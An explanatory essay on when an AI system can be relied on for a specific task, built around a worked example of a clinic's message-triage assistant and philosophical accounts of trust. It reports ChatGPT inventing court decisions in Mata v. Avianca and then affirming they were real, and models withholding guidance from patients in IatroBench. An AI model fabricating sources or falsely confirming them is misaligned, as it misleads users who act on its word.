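# When an AI system can be relied on for a task, and what defeats that reliance

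## What it means to rely on an AI system for a task

Relying on an AI system means acting on its output, or believing it, without fully checking it. Doctors, programmers, loan officers and people with tax questions all do this, mostly because full checking can take as long as doing the work by hand. Whether they are right to do so is a question for statistics, safety engineering and epistemology (the study of knowledge and good reasons for belief). It can be answered only for a specific task, though people tend to ask it about a system as a whole, as when a buyer wants to know whether a product is trustworthy.

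### A month of messages

A clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a month, of which 4% are urgent. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) recommends using software to sort messages because staff at a busy practice cannot read them all in time. The clinic's AI assistant marks each message urgent or routine and writes a one-line reason. It correctly marks 95% of the urgent messages and 90% of the routine ones. Weighing staff time against harm to patients, the clinic counts a missed urgent message as 200 times as bad as a nurse having to read one message.

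These percentages mean that, of the 400 urgent messages in a month, the assistant marks 380 as urgent and 20 as routine. Of the 9,600 routine messages, it marks 8,640 as routine and 960 as urgent.

| | Marked urgent | Marked routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Routine messages | 960 | 8,640 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,340 | 8,660 | 10,000 |

A nurse sees the assistant's verdict but not whether the message is truly urgent, so the error rate for each verdict matters more to her than the error rate for each type of message. Of the assistant's 8,660 "routine" verdicts, 20 are wrong (0.23%, or one in 433). Of its 1,340 "urgent" verdicts, 960 are wrong (72%). The overall error rate for the month, 9.8% (980 mistakes in 10,000 messages), is close to neither. It is also higher than the 4% error rate of a program that marked every message routine, which would be useless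 because it would miss every urgent patient.

### One assistant, several tasks

Whether the clinic's assistant is trustworthy depends on how the clinic uses its verdicts, even if the software and its error rates stay the same. If the nurses read all 10,000 messages anyway and use the verdicts only to decide which to read first, a miss delays a reading and a false alarm makes the order slightly worse. The assistant could be much less accurate and still be useful. If the clinic instead closes every "routine" message unread, nobody reads the messages of 20 urgent patients a month, at 200 units each. If the clinic sent an ambulance on every "urgent" verdict, it would send 960 needless ambulances a month.

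Whether the clinic can rely on the assistant also depends on what the messages are about. A billing query that waits a few days too long is an annoyance, but a message about chest pain may not be able to wait an hour. The 95% is an average over all 400 urgent messages, so the 20 misses may be scattered, or most of them may come from patients who describe heart trouble as indigestion. The clinic could therefore sensibly rely on the assistant for one task and not the other, letting it sort billing queries on its own but forbidding it to dismiss anything that might be chest pain.

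People already talk about trusting one another for particular tasks. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mentions a schoolteacher whom she would trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Standards bodies do something similar. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a definition of validation that refers to requirements "for a specific intended use". A NIST glossary entry likewise ties the trustworthiness of a person or an enterprise to performing specific tasks.

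### The basic terms

Reliance differs from trust: *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A nurse who leaves messages unread because an AI assistant marked them "routine" is relying on the assistant, however she feels about it. If she is also confident that it will help her patients, she trusts it. Either can occur without the other. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of a chair and the weather, which people depend on but, in the view of many philosophers, do not trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as the nurse might when her clinic is short-staffed.

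Reliability, by contrast, is a system's ability to perform as required over a given time and under given conditions. The assistant is reliable for the clinic if it catches about 95% of urgent messages, month after month, in the kind of mail the clinic gets.

An error rate is the share of a particular set of outputs that are wrong. The clinic's assistant has an error rate of 9.8% over all messages, 5% over urgent messages and 0.23% over "routine" verdicts, and a salesman could honestly quote any of them. A miss, or false negative, is an urgent message that the assistant marks routine, which happens 20 times a month. A false alarm, or false positive, is a routine message that it marks urgent, which happens 960 times a month.

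The base rate is how common something is before anyone applies the system. At the clinic, it is the 4% of messages that are urgent. How often a verdict is wrong depends on the base rate as well as on the assistant's skill. If an out-of-hours service used the same assistant, with the same skill, but 20% of its messages were urgent, the assistant would miss 100 urgent messages out of 10,000 and correctly pass 7,200 routine ones. Of its "routine" verdicts, 1.4% would be wrong, which is six times the clinic's rate.

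The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covers the vocabulary that comes from AI. A language model is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can generate, translate or summarise text. The clinic's assistant uses one to read a message and write its verdict and reason. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings. The assistant as described is not an agent, but it would become one if the clinic let it question patients, book their appointments and call the ambulance by itself. Reliance would then be harder to take back, because a nurse can overrule a label before anything happens but cannot recall an ambulance that has already arrived. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks. For the clinic, it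 might be a collection of old patient messages that doctors have already sorted. A good score would reflect performance on those messages, which may not resemble the clinic's own.

A belief is justified when the person who holds it has good enough grounds for thinking it true. If the clinic has tested the assistant on the clinic's own mail and found 0.23% of "routine" verdicts wrong, a nurse who knows this is justified in believing that the next "routine" message is routine. She will still be wrong in 20 cases a month, but her reliance in those cases is as justified as in the other 8,640. A belief can also be true without being justified, as when someone guesses correctly.

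A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens a justification. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the output is false. For example, the assistant marks a message routine, and then the patient's daughter calls to say that he has collapsed. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the output is poor evidence, whether or not it is true. If the nurse learns that a software fault has cut off every message after its first line, she has no particular reason to think this patient is in danger, but the assistant's verdict no longer gives her any reason to think he is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a visitor to a factory who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line and then hears that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is now weak evidence that they are.

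### Whether people rely, whether they should, and whether they know

Talk about trust in AI often runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Whether people rely on the system is a matter of behaviour, and the clinic could settle it by counting in its logs how many "routine" messages the nurses open. People can rely on a system too much or too little for the task. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They call inappropriate reliance misuse, and the rejection of a capable system disuse.

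To find out whether the system deserves reliance for this task, the clinic has to have clinicians read a sample of messages, including "routine" ones, and compare their judgments with the assistant's. The nurses' habits and opinions are not evidence either way. A staff training day that made everyone feel warmer towards the assistant would change the logs but not the results of this comparison. That is a good reason to agree with *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which deals with health questions that people ask language models, that the aim is appropriate reliance rather than the greatest possible trust.

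Whether a system deserves reliance is separate from whether the person relying on it has good reason to think so, which depends on what she knows. Philosophers have long made the same distinction about trust between people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is "well-grounded" if the trusted person is trustworthy, and it can be "justified" by good evidence even when that person is not.

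The answers can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose the assistant performs exactly as in the table, which is good enough for the clinic's purpose, and a nurse has stopped opening anything marked routine because its one-line reasons read like a good colleague's notes. She relies on it and it deserves her reliance, yet she has no good reason to think so, since fluent notes are poor evidence of accurate sorting. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) discusses a user whose trust comes from a polished interface, and suggests changing the system's real performance to see whether the trust changes with it. If the supplier replaced the assistant with a version that wrote equally good notes but caught only 60% of urgent messages, misses would rise from 20 a month to 160, and the nurse would probably still leave the routine messages unopened.

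Experience with the assistant would do little to correct her. She opens the 1,340 messages marked urgent, finds that 960 are routine, and may well conclude that the assistant errs on the side of caution. She doesn't see the urgent messages it missed, because they are all among the ones she doesn't open. She could get the evidence she lacks without running a test herself, if someone she has reason to believe told her that the clinic had run a sound one and what it found.

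### What can defeat reliance, and the order of the work

Later discoveries can undo the justification that good test results give for relying on a system. Five problems in particular need checking. Hallucination is content that a model states as fact although it is false or unsupported by its sources, such as a one-line reason that cites a normal temperature the patient never reported. Systematic bias is error that falls more on some groups or cases, or leans in one direction, and so does not average out. It would be present if most of the 20 misses were patients writing in a second language. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and those it now receives, such as when an outbreak fills the inbox with symptoms that were rare in the test messages. Adversarial vulnerability is the possibility that someone can choose inputs or data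 that make the system fail. For example, a patient might work out which words get a message marked "urgent" and use them to jump the queue. Miscalibration is a mismatch between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The assistant would be miscalibrated if it marked a batch of verdicts "99% sure" and one in ten was wrong.

Someone deciding whether to rely on such an assistant first writes down the task, because whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the task. The clinic then uses its costs of 1 and 200 to set the error limit, the highest error rate at which relying on the output still costs less than checking it. With that limit, it can gather evidence and know how much is enough. It checks for the five conditions after that, because a defeater matters only if there is already a justification for relying on the assistant. For each weakness it finds, it works out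 which verdicts, if any, the weakness makes unreliable. Then it decides how far to rely on the assistant. For example, it may accept "routine" for a bill but never for chest pain. It also settles in advance what will reopen the decision, such as a new version of the model or a new group of patients.

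## What makes an AI system trustworthy for a task

Before the clinic can find out whether its assistant deserves reliance, it has to decide what would make it deserve reliance. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several answers. Trustworthiness may depend on how well a system performs its function, whether it meets a stated contract, how often it is right, or whether it gives users the means to judge its output. Sceptics reply that no present AI system is trustworthy, only reliable at most. The clinic's answer affects what it inspects and sometimes whether it uses the assistant.

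### Doing what the system is for

Companies and governments have published many lists of features that trustworthy AI should have. An expert group set up by the European Commission lists seven requirements, including transparency, accountability and technical robustness. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that such lists do not explain why a feature belongs on them. On their account, a person is trustworthy to do something if she is strongly disposed to meet her obligations to do it. Software has functions, and a function sets a standard for what a thing ought to do, even if the thing has no conscience or intentions. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood, and one that stops is malfunctioning.

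An AI system is maximally trustworthy for a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet the obligations that its function gives it for that task. The closer it comes to that maximum, the more trustworthy it is. People can call it trustworthy outright once it passes a threshold, which depends on the context and what they need from it.

A system's design function is what its makers intended it to do. Its etiological function is what things of its kind have done in the past that helps explain why they still exist, as cutting does for knives. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed but is still untrustworthy, because such systems exist to recognise tumours. Similarly, a supplier could not defend an assistant that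 overlooked chest pain by saying that the specification never mentioned it.

The account also explains why different systems need different features. Simion and Kelp think a system that scores loan applicants should be explainable, because applicants need to know why they were rejected in order to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may need to explain much less to patients, who could understand little of the explanation in complicated cases.

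YouTube's recommender system is the standard counterexample. Its developers optimise it to keep people watching, and researchers have found that it recommends a disproportionate amount of conspiracy content. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, presents a dilemma. If every function creates relevant obligations, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, a result he considers hopeless. If only functions of representing the world accurately are relevant, the cancer system still qualifies as trustworthy, but AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes useful programs, and most other AI systems do not.

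Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, accept the result that Carter rejects, provided that the task is named. The recommender is trustworthy for keeping people watching, but not for preventing belief in conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a gangster who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders and is, to that extent, a trustworthy gang member. In their view, the harm is a reason to use the recommender with caution, modify it or give it up, but does not affect how trustworthy it is. Rune Nyrup raised the same objection, and they give him the same answer. He would derive a system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. They argue that this would make factory machines subject to moral norms merely because they took over human work.

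The reply is consistent, but it makes the answer depend on which task someone names, and a product's function may not be the task its buyer cares about. Suppose clinics buy message-sorting software mainly because it reduces the hours nurses spend reading. Saving those hours would then help explain why such software exists, and a program that marked all 10,000 messages routine would perform that function perfectly. A clinic using this account should therefore find out why this kind of product has stayed on the market and whether that is also what its patients need.

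It would then look at how strongly the assistant is disposed to do that job in normal conditions, because a function creates obligations only in those conditions. Kelp and Simion point out that a satnav violates no obligation if nobody ever installs it in a car. Likewise, an assistant may not be malfunctioning if it fails on messages in a language its makers never meant it to handle, but the clinic still cannot rely on it for those messages.

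### Keeping a stated contract

Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI is trust that a system will keep some contract, meaning a stated behaviour in a stated context. People choose the contract, which might concern correct answers, equal treatment of two groups or the protection of private data. Each item on the European list could also supply one. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does, so she must see some risk in relying on it.

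A contract can also cover where a system goes wrong. Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals which kinds of case it tends to get right, a user can sensibly trust it on those. Similarly, a nurse who knew that the assistant was good with infections and poor with heart trouble could sensibly trust it on infections.

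The clinic needs a contract about missed urgent patients rather than overall accuracy. If the clinic asked for "at least 95% of verdicts right", the assistant would fail, since it is right 90.2% of the time. A program that marked every message routine would meet that requirement, with 96% right, while missing all 400 urgent patients.

On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. The clinic can test for this by first measuring how much the nurses trust the assistant, for instance by the share of "routine" messages they leave unopened. Then it changes the assistant's performance by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, while keeping the look of the screen and the style of the notes the same. Finally, it measures the nurses' trust again. The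 size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. If the nurses leave just as many messages unopened after the clinic severely handicaps the assistant, something other than performance is sustaining their trust.

A trial on old messages with known answers would not measure trust, because trust requires a risk. The clinic would have to use live mail and have a second nurse read every message behind the scenes to protect patients from harm, at a cost of 10,000 units for a month.

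The test would also have to let users' ordinary checks run before the final measurement of trust. A nurse whose trust is based on regular audits cannot detect a secret change made to the assistant overnight, but her trust is warranted if she would trust it less after the next audit. Even then, the test shows only whether trust changes with performance. Nurses who trust the assistant far too much could still pass the test, because they may trust it a little less when it gets worse.

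### Being right often enough

Computational reliabilism is a theory of when people are justified in believing a computer's output. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek extended this view to computational processes in 2018. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines computational reliabilism as the view that someone is justified in accepting an output as adequate for a task if and only if the process behind it is reliable for that task.

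A process is reliable for a task if it usually gives adequate results across the kinds of cases people use it for. What counts as adequate depends on the field. Predictions mainly need to be accurate, but when the stakes are high, the process must also treat uncertainty carefully, stay within its intended scope and strike an acceptable balance between kinds of error.

That last item matters at the clinic. The assistant's "routine" verdicts are right 99.77% of the time, so they count as usually right, but its "urgent" verdicts are right only 28% of the time. A nurse would not be justified in accepting an "urgent" verdict if the task is to say which patients are in danger. The same verdict may be adequate for choosing which messages she should read first, because missing an urgent message does far more harm than reading one needlessly. The definition also requires deciding which cases to count,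 since the assistant could be reliable for the clinic's mail as a whole but unreliable for messages about chest pain.

Nobody can observe reliability directly, so Ferrario and colleagues describe three kinds of indicator that give evidence of it:

- **Technical performance** covers accuracy, typical errors, maintenance and how well the system copes with changed conditions. The clinic's figures of 95% and 90% belong here.
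- **Fit with knowledge of the field** concerns whether the developers have translated its concepts properly. If they trained the assistant on how quickly staff answered old messages, "urgent" may really mean "likely to get a quick answer", which is a poor substitute for medical urgency.
- **Social practices** include audits, stress tests and open argument among developers, clinicians, nurses and the public. These make it possible to challenge a claim of reliability and to correct it.

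No indicator is enough in every setting, and a convincing one can stop being convincing when methods or standards change. Occasional errors do not make a system unreliable, but an accumulation of them would. Ferrario and colleagues apply the same definition to a person and an AI system working together, so that a patient or a regulator could accept their joint verdict.

Taken literally, the definition would justify the nurse who leaves "routine" messages unopened because the notes read well, since the process is reliable. This is odd, because she has no idea that it is. It makes more sense to say that reliability bears on whether the assistant deserves reliance, and that the indicators are reasons the clinic can have for thinking it does. Ferrario and colleagues come close to this view when they treat finding the indicators as the key to justifying someone's belief in an output.

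### Giving the user grounds to judge

An accurate system can still leave its user unable to tell when to rely on it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, therefore assess the relation between a particular user and a particular output. They presuppose accuracy and add three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility:** the system makes the limits of its competence visible, tells the user what to do about them, and does not drop the warning when she asks it to confirm its answer.
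- **Epistemic access:** the user can check whether the evidence supports the claim, see why the system selected that evidence, and challenge the result.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system does not discount what people say because of signs of who they are, and takes seriously the needs of people without professional standing.

A humble assistant at the clinic would flag a message that depends on a photograph it cannot interpret, and tell the nurse to look at the photograph herself. To provide access, it would point to the words in the message that led to its label in a one-line reason, and let her overrule the label. To resist injustice, it would give "my chest feels tight" the same priority as the equivalent medical term.

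The case *Mata v. Avianca* illustrates the need for humility. Two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Karnatak and colleagues identify two failures by the system, in addition to the lawyers' failure to check. ChatGPT presented the decisions without a warning, and when one of the lawyers asked whether they were real, it said they were. A more cautious first answer would not have been enough if ChatGPT had still told the lawyer the decisions were real.

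IatroBench, a medical benchmark, presented the same clinical facts to five models in 22 scenarios, either as a patient's question or as a doctor's consultation. The models gave more complete guidance to the doctor. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem got only a generic referral. A clinic that checked only for false statements would miss this problem, and ordinary safety checks can miss it too. In 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful, an automated judge found no harm from withheld help.

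Karnatak and colleagues hold that all three conditions are necessary and that doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. An average score could therefore hide a serious failure. They acknowledge that humility has drawbacks. When the library of AVA-AI, a research tool with more than 2,200 professional users, held about 50 reports, the tool declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions, and users took this as a sign that it was not very capable. After the library grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could recognise a refusal as a judgement that the evidence was insufficient.

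Some systems may not need all three. People can reasonably rely on a smoke alarm that indicates no uncertainty and gives no reasons, because someone else has tested it. Karnatak and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that their framework applies less to outputs that serve only as operational signals. The assistant's label is close to such a signal if the clinic uses it only to order a queue. Its one-line reason is different, because a nurse may read it as she would a colleague's opinion. Karnatak and colleagues also set no thresholds, so the clinic would have to decide how much humility or access is enough.

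*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related set of requirements for AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and change what people know. Such a system should be demonstrably competent, its claims should be open to refutation, and it should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful, admitting its limits and revising its conclusions. These requirements overlap a good deal with humility and access. For instance, to make its claims open to refutation, the system should be able to state when a conclusion would no longer hold, such as "routine unless the fever lasts more than three days".

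The two frameworks differ over fairness and over where trustworthiness comes from. Marchal and colleagues discuss fairness as one possible goal for society's knowledge as a whole, whereas Karnatak and colleagues hold that unfair treatment alone makes reliance unwarranted. Marchal and colleagues also argue that part of a system's trustworthiness comes from the institutions around it, just as peer review and penalties for dishonesty help make human experts trustworthy. A clinic that followed this view would examine its own audit procedures as well as the assistant.

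### Whether anyone can trust an AI system

All of these proposals call software "trustworthy", which many philosophers think is a mistake because they regard trust as more than reliance. In Annette Baier's work, the difference is that failed trust can amount to betrayal, whereas a failed expectation causes disappointment. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) applies this distinction to robots and takes betrayal to involve self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot that breaks down or is less capable than people hoped can therefore only disappoint them, and people who treat it as a dependable tool are relying on it without trusting it.

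That paper also quotes Lars Hertzberg, who holds that trusting someone means trusting *him*, not certain things about him. If he is right, trust for a particular task is not really trust, and O'Neill's trust in the schoolteacher is a kind of reliance.

In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song argues that trustworthiness requires goodwill, which present AI lacks, so present AI can be reliable at best. She also objects that if Simion and Kelp were right, AI systems could betray us, which she finds implausible. She suggests trusting the network a system belongs to, provided its people are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. The clinic's network includes its nurses, its managers and the supplier. On this view, the clinic would need to know both how often the assistant makes mistakes and whether the supplier would admit a fault.

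Kelp and Simion reply that betrayal and disappointment involve the failure of different kinds of expectation. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley about a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work. Others can predict that he will bring them, and may be disappointed if he does not, but they cannot feel betrayed, because he had no duty to bring them. They argue that an AI system can betray us in this sense because its function creates norms, so people can expect it to work in the stronger sense that it *ought* to.

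They also note that people ordinarily talk of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old one, so the sceptic has to explain why so many people are mistaken. Their practical worry is that patients may refuse to rely on AI systems they do not trust, even though such systems are now much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers.

Kelp and Simion disagree with Song about networks. They argue that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine is reliable, so good intentions and reliable machines are not enough to make it deserve trust.

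Their objection to the networks is strong, but the argument about betrayal is less convincing, because a failing heart also departs from a norm and few people would say that it had betrayed its owner. The practical worry shows why it would be useful if patients could trust AI, but not that they can. Reliance does not always require trust, as the example of the short-staffed nurse shows.

The dispute also affects whether an AI system can be called honest or dishonest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that calling something either one presupposes that there can be reasons to trust or distrust it. The non-agentic "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio proposes could then be neither honest nor dishonest. If Simion and Kelp are right about trustworthiness, however, the concept of honesty could apply to it. The clinic doesn't need to settle this question, because notes that mention symptoms patients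 never reported are a reason not to rely on the assistant, whether or not "dishonest" is the right word.

### Where the choice changes the verdict

Every account requires the system to perform well enough at what people rely on it for, and none treats a single correct output or a user's confidence as sufficient. They also apply to something narrower than the whole system, whether an obligation, a contract, a task or one person's use of one output. Even Hertzberg's point about trusting the whole person allows reliance to vary from task to task.

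As a working definition, an AI system has task-relative trustworthiness if it is fit to be relied on for a stated task, in a stated setting, within a stated tolerance for error. A sceptic can read "trustworthy" as "reliable enough" without changing what the clinic has to do.

The accounts lead to different conclusions in less straightforward cases. For example, the assistant may work well while a nurse relies on it only because its notes are fluent. Or its overall figures may be good even though it misses urgent messages far more often when patients describe their symptoms in everyday words.

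| Account | Reliance based only on fluent notes | More misses for patients who use everyday words |
|---|---|---|
| Function (Simion and Kelp) | The assistant is trustworthy, whatever the nurse's reasons | Depends on whether its function includes serving these patients equally well |
| Contract (Jacovi and colleagues) | The assistant is trustworthy, but her trust is unwarranted | Untrustworthy if the contract covers these patients separately |
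| Reliability (Ferrario and colleagues) | Justified, if one takes the definition literally | May be reliable for all mail but not for theirs |
| Relation to the user (Karnatak and colleagues) | Unwarranted if the notes give her no real grounds | Fails, however good the average |
| Scepticism (Song) | She can rely on it, but trust is misplaced | Trust in the network is in doubt, because one part is unreliable for these patients |

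The clinic can use different accounts for different purposes. A contract is the best starting point because it requires the clinic to state what it is counting on, instead of leaving that to the supplier or the product's history. The three kinds of reliability indicator can then provide evidence that the assistant meets its terms. Humility and access matter most if nurses will use the one-line reasons to form their own opinions, and less if the labels only put messages in order. Fairness matters in both uses, because a patient whose message goes to the bottom of the queue may wait too long even if no nurse reads the assistant's reason. If the contract sets a separate limit on misses among patients who use everyday words, the clinic can settle much of the disagreement about those patients by counting the misses.

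## Writing down the task and the error it can bear

Before anyone tests the assistant, the clinic has to write down what the assistant will do and how often it may be wrong. Defining the task is hard because the error rate for a "routine" label on a single message depends on which other messages the clinic groups it with. Setting a tolerable error rate is hard because it depends on the consequences of errors, which the staff have probably never put into numbers.

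### The parts of a task specification

A task specification states in writing what goes into a system, what comes out, who uses the output and for what, in which setting, and with which exclusions. Medicine has long needed something similar for drugs. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) starts from London and Kimmelman's view that a drug becomes a treatment only at a particular dose, for patients with a particular diagnosis, judged by a particular outcome. Researchers run trials to find the combination that works best and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful. A doctor then has to judge whether a patient is enough like those in the trial.

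Ratti and Zuchowski propose a matching record for machine learning. It covers the intended users and uses, the hardware and software, the input data, and the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them. Such a record gives reasons to think that a system works in the setting where its makers developed it, and it lets a buyer compare that setting with her own. The clinic mostly needs the comparison. If the supplier tested the assistant on daytime messages to a city hospital, good results there are weak evidence about how it will perform at a rural practice at night.

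For the clinic, the specification might look like this:

| Part | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The text of one message that a patient or a patient's parent sends through the clinic's website |
| Output | "Urgent" or "routine", with a one-line reason; "urgent" means that a clinician should act the same day |
| Users | Nurses who have finished a short training session on the assistant |
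| Decision | Whether a nurse reads the message; nurses read everything marked "urgent", and office staff deal with the rest |
| Setting | This clinic, day and night, with about 10,000 messages a month, 4% of them urgent |
| Exclusions | Telephone transcripts, letters from hospitals, and any use of the label or the reason to choose a treatment |
| Fallback | If the assistant gives no label, or is out of service, a nurse reads the message |
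| Version | The supplier's release number, the underlying language model and the instructions it runs with |

The decision is the easiest entry to leave out, because it describes the clinic rather than the software. Ferrario and colleagues define a prediction task by its inputs, its outputs and a loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of wrong answer is. They separately describe the protocol by which a person consults the system. Two clinics with identical software and mail therefore have different tasks if a miss is worse at one than at the other. Their protocols differ if nurses at one see the label before they read a message and nurses at the other see it afterwards.

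The entry for users helps to establish whether a person or the system made a mistake. Citing SPIRIT-AI, a set of guidelines for the protocols of clinical trials that involve AI, Ratti and Zuchowski say that nobody can tell this afterwards if the instructions for the system are vague. The version matters because the figures of 95% and 90% belong to one release, and the next may do better or worse. The fallback prevents a failure that is easier to miss, in which an outage leaves messages without a label and the office software files them with the routine ones.

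### Which messages count

Even a complete specification leaves open which error rate applies to a given message. The assistant's "routine" verdicts are wrong 0.23% of the time, but that is the figure for all of them together. Suppose that the clinic breaks the month down by sender and by hour:

| "Routine" verdicts on | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 8,660 | 20 | 0.23% |
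| Messages from children's parents | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% |
| Messages sent at night | 1,000 | 8 | 0.80% |
| Parents' messages sent at night | 150 | 0 | Too few to tell |

A mother writes at two in the morning about her son's rash, and the assistant marks the message routine. Her message belongs in every row of the table. The clinic's error limit, derived below, is 0.5%, so whether a nurse should read the message depends on which row is used.

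Philosophers call this the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raised it against the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Computational reliabilism derives from this theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief came from using her eyes, and people are usually right when they do that. It also came from judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which people nearly always get right when the leaf is as distinctive as a maple's. And because she was looking through a pane of glass, it came from classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people usually get wrong. Only a kind of event can have a success rate, and this event belongs to endlessly many kinds.

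Conee and Feldman require three things of a solution. It must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and not smuggle in another standard, for example by making "belief based on adequate evidence" one of the kinds. They compare choosing the kind case by case with explaining horse races by saying that the winner was "the suitable type" of horse, and deciding what "suitable" means after the race. Suppliers can do something close to this in good faith, for example by choosing the category "routine" after looking through the clinic's results and then advertising "99.85% of routine verdicts correct" for parents' messages.

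Some philosophers look for the right class in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* recounts how Erik Olsson draws on Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people naming objects overwhelmingly chose a middle level of generality, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". In one study, at least 530 of 540 answers agreed. Jönsson later found similar agreement when people watched clips and described how the characters reached their conclusions. At the clinic, most people would say that the nurse went by the assistant's label. That description puts all 8,660 verdicts into one class and hides the trouble at night.

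Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, defines the relevant class psychologically, as the complete procedure by which a mind gets from input to belief, together with the value of anything that systematically affects the processing, as lighting affects vision. This gives usefully narrow classes for eyesight. It helps less in the clinic, because a nurse processes a "routine" label the same way at any hour, so the whole pile ends up in one class again.

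James Beebe's proposal would separate out the night messages, because it divides a class by every factor that changes its success rate until no such division remains. Dutant and Olsson object that this either fails to pick out a single class or ends by separating the true beliefs from the false ones. The 20 missed messages must differ from the other 8,640 in some way, and someone determined enough could find a description that fits only them. Dividing the messages by that description would put all the errors in one class, but it wouldn't help anyone judge how reliable the system will be on tomorrow's mail.

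The clinic would still face this problem if it rejected reliabilism. Bishop argues that the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because people often defend a belief by pointing out that they reached it by a reliable method, and they then have to explain why that method's record is the relevant one. The clinic hopes to defend its reliance on the assistant in the same way.

Conee and Feldman think context seldom settles the matter, but they describe a case where it does. A man called Jones says he has three ways to start his old car, which are rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows what he means because he has already listed the classes. A task specification can deliberately list the classes in the same way.

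Setting a policy for thousands of messages also helps the clinic. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses the equivalent problem in statistics, using the example of Alfred, who attended a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 people paid. Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten scouts there paid. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid. He is the only Canadian scout, so the data don't determine how likely he is to have paid. People in narrower classes resemble him more closely, but there are fewer of them to count.

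When someone makes many predictions, however, two methods that often disagree can be tested on the cases where they disagree. If there are enough of those cases, at least one method will turn out to be wrong about them. The mother's message has an error rate of 0.15% when judged by sender and 0.80% when judged by hour. The clinic cannot settle which rate is right for her message alone, but it gets 150 such verdicts a month, or 1,800 a year, and nurses can read those and count the misses.

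These ideas suggest a working rule. Before looking at any results, the clinic groups all the verdicts it plans to treat alike into one class, in this case every "routine" verdict on a message that no nurse will read. It splits the class only where it can give a reason in advance to expect the error rate, or the consequences of an error, to differ enough to change the decision. Staff must also be able to tell which side of the split a message falls on when it arrives. The clinic stops splitting when a class becomes too small to test, and a nurse reads the messages in that class until there are enough cases to test it.

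Night-time passes this test, because people who write at two in the morning may well be sicker on average, and every message carries a time. So a nurse reads the mother's message. Wednesdays fail because there is no reason to expect people who write then to be sicker. "Messages that the assistant gets wrong" fails because nobody can identify them on arrival. The rule is for choosing classes that suit a decision. It does not explain what makes a belief justified, so it would not satisfy Conee and Feldman, but the clinic does not need that explanation.

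### How official texts tie trust to use

Regulators and standards bodies deal with the same difficulty by making someone name the use in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this use the context of use. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs, defines the term as a model's specific role and scope in answering a stated question. The draft defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use.

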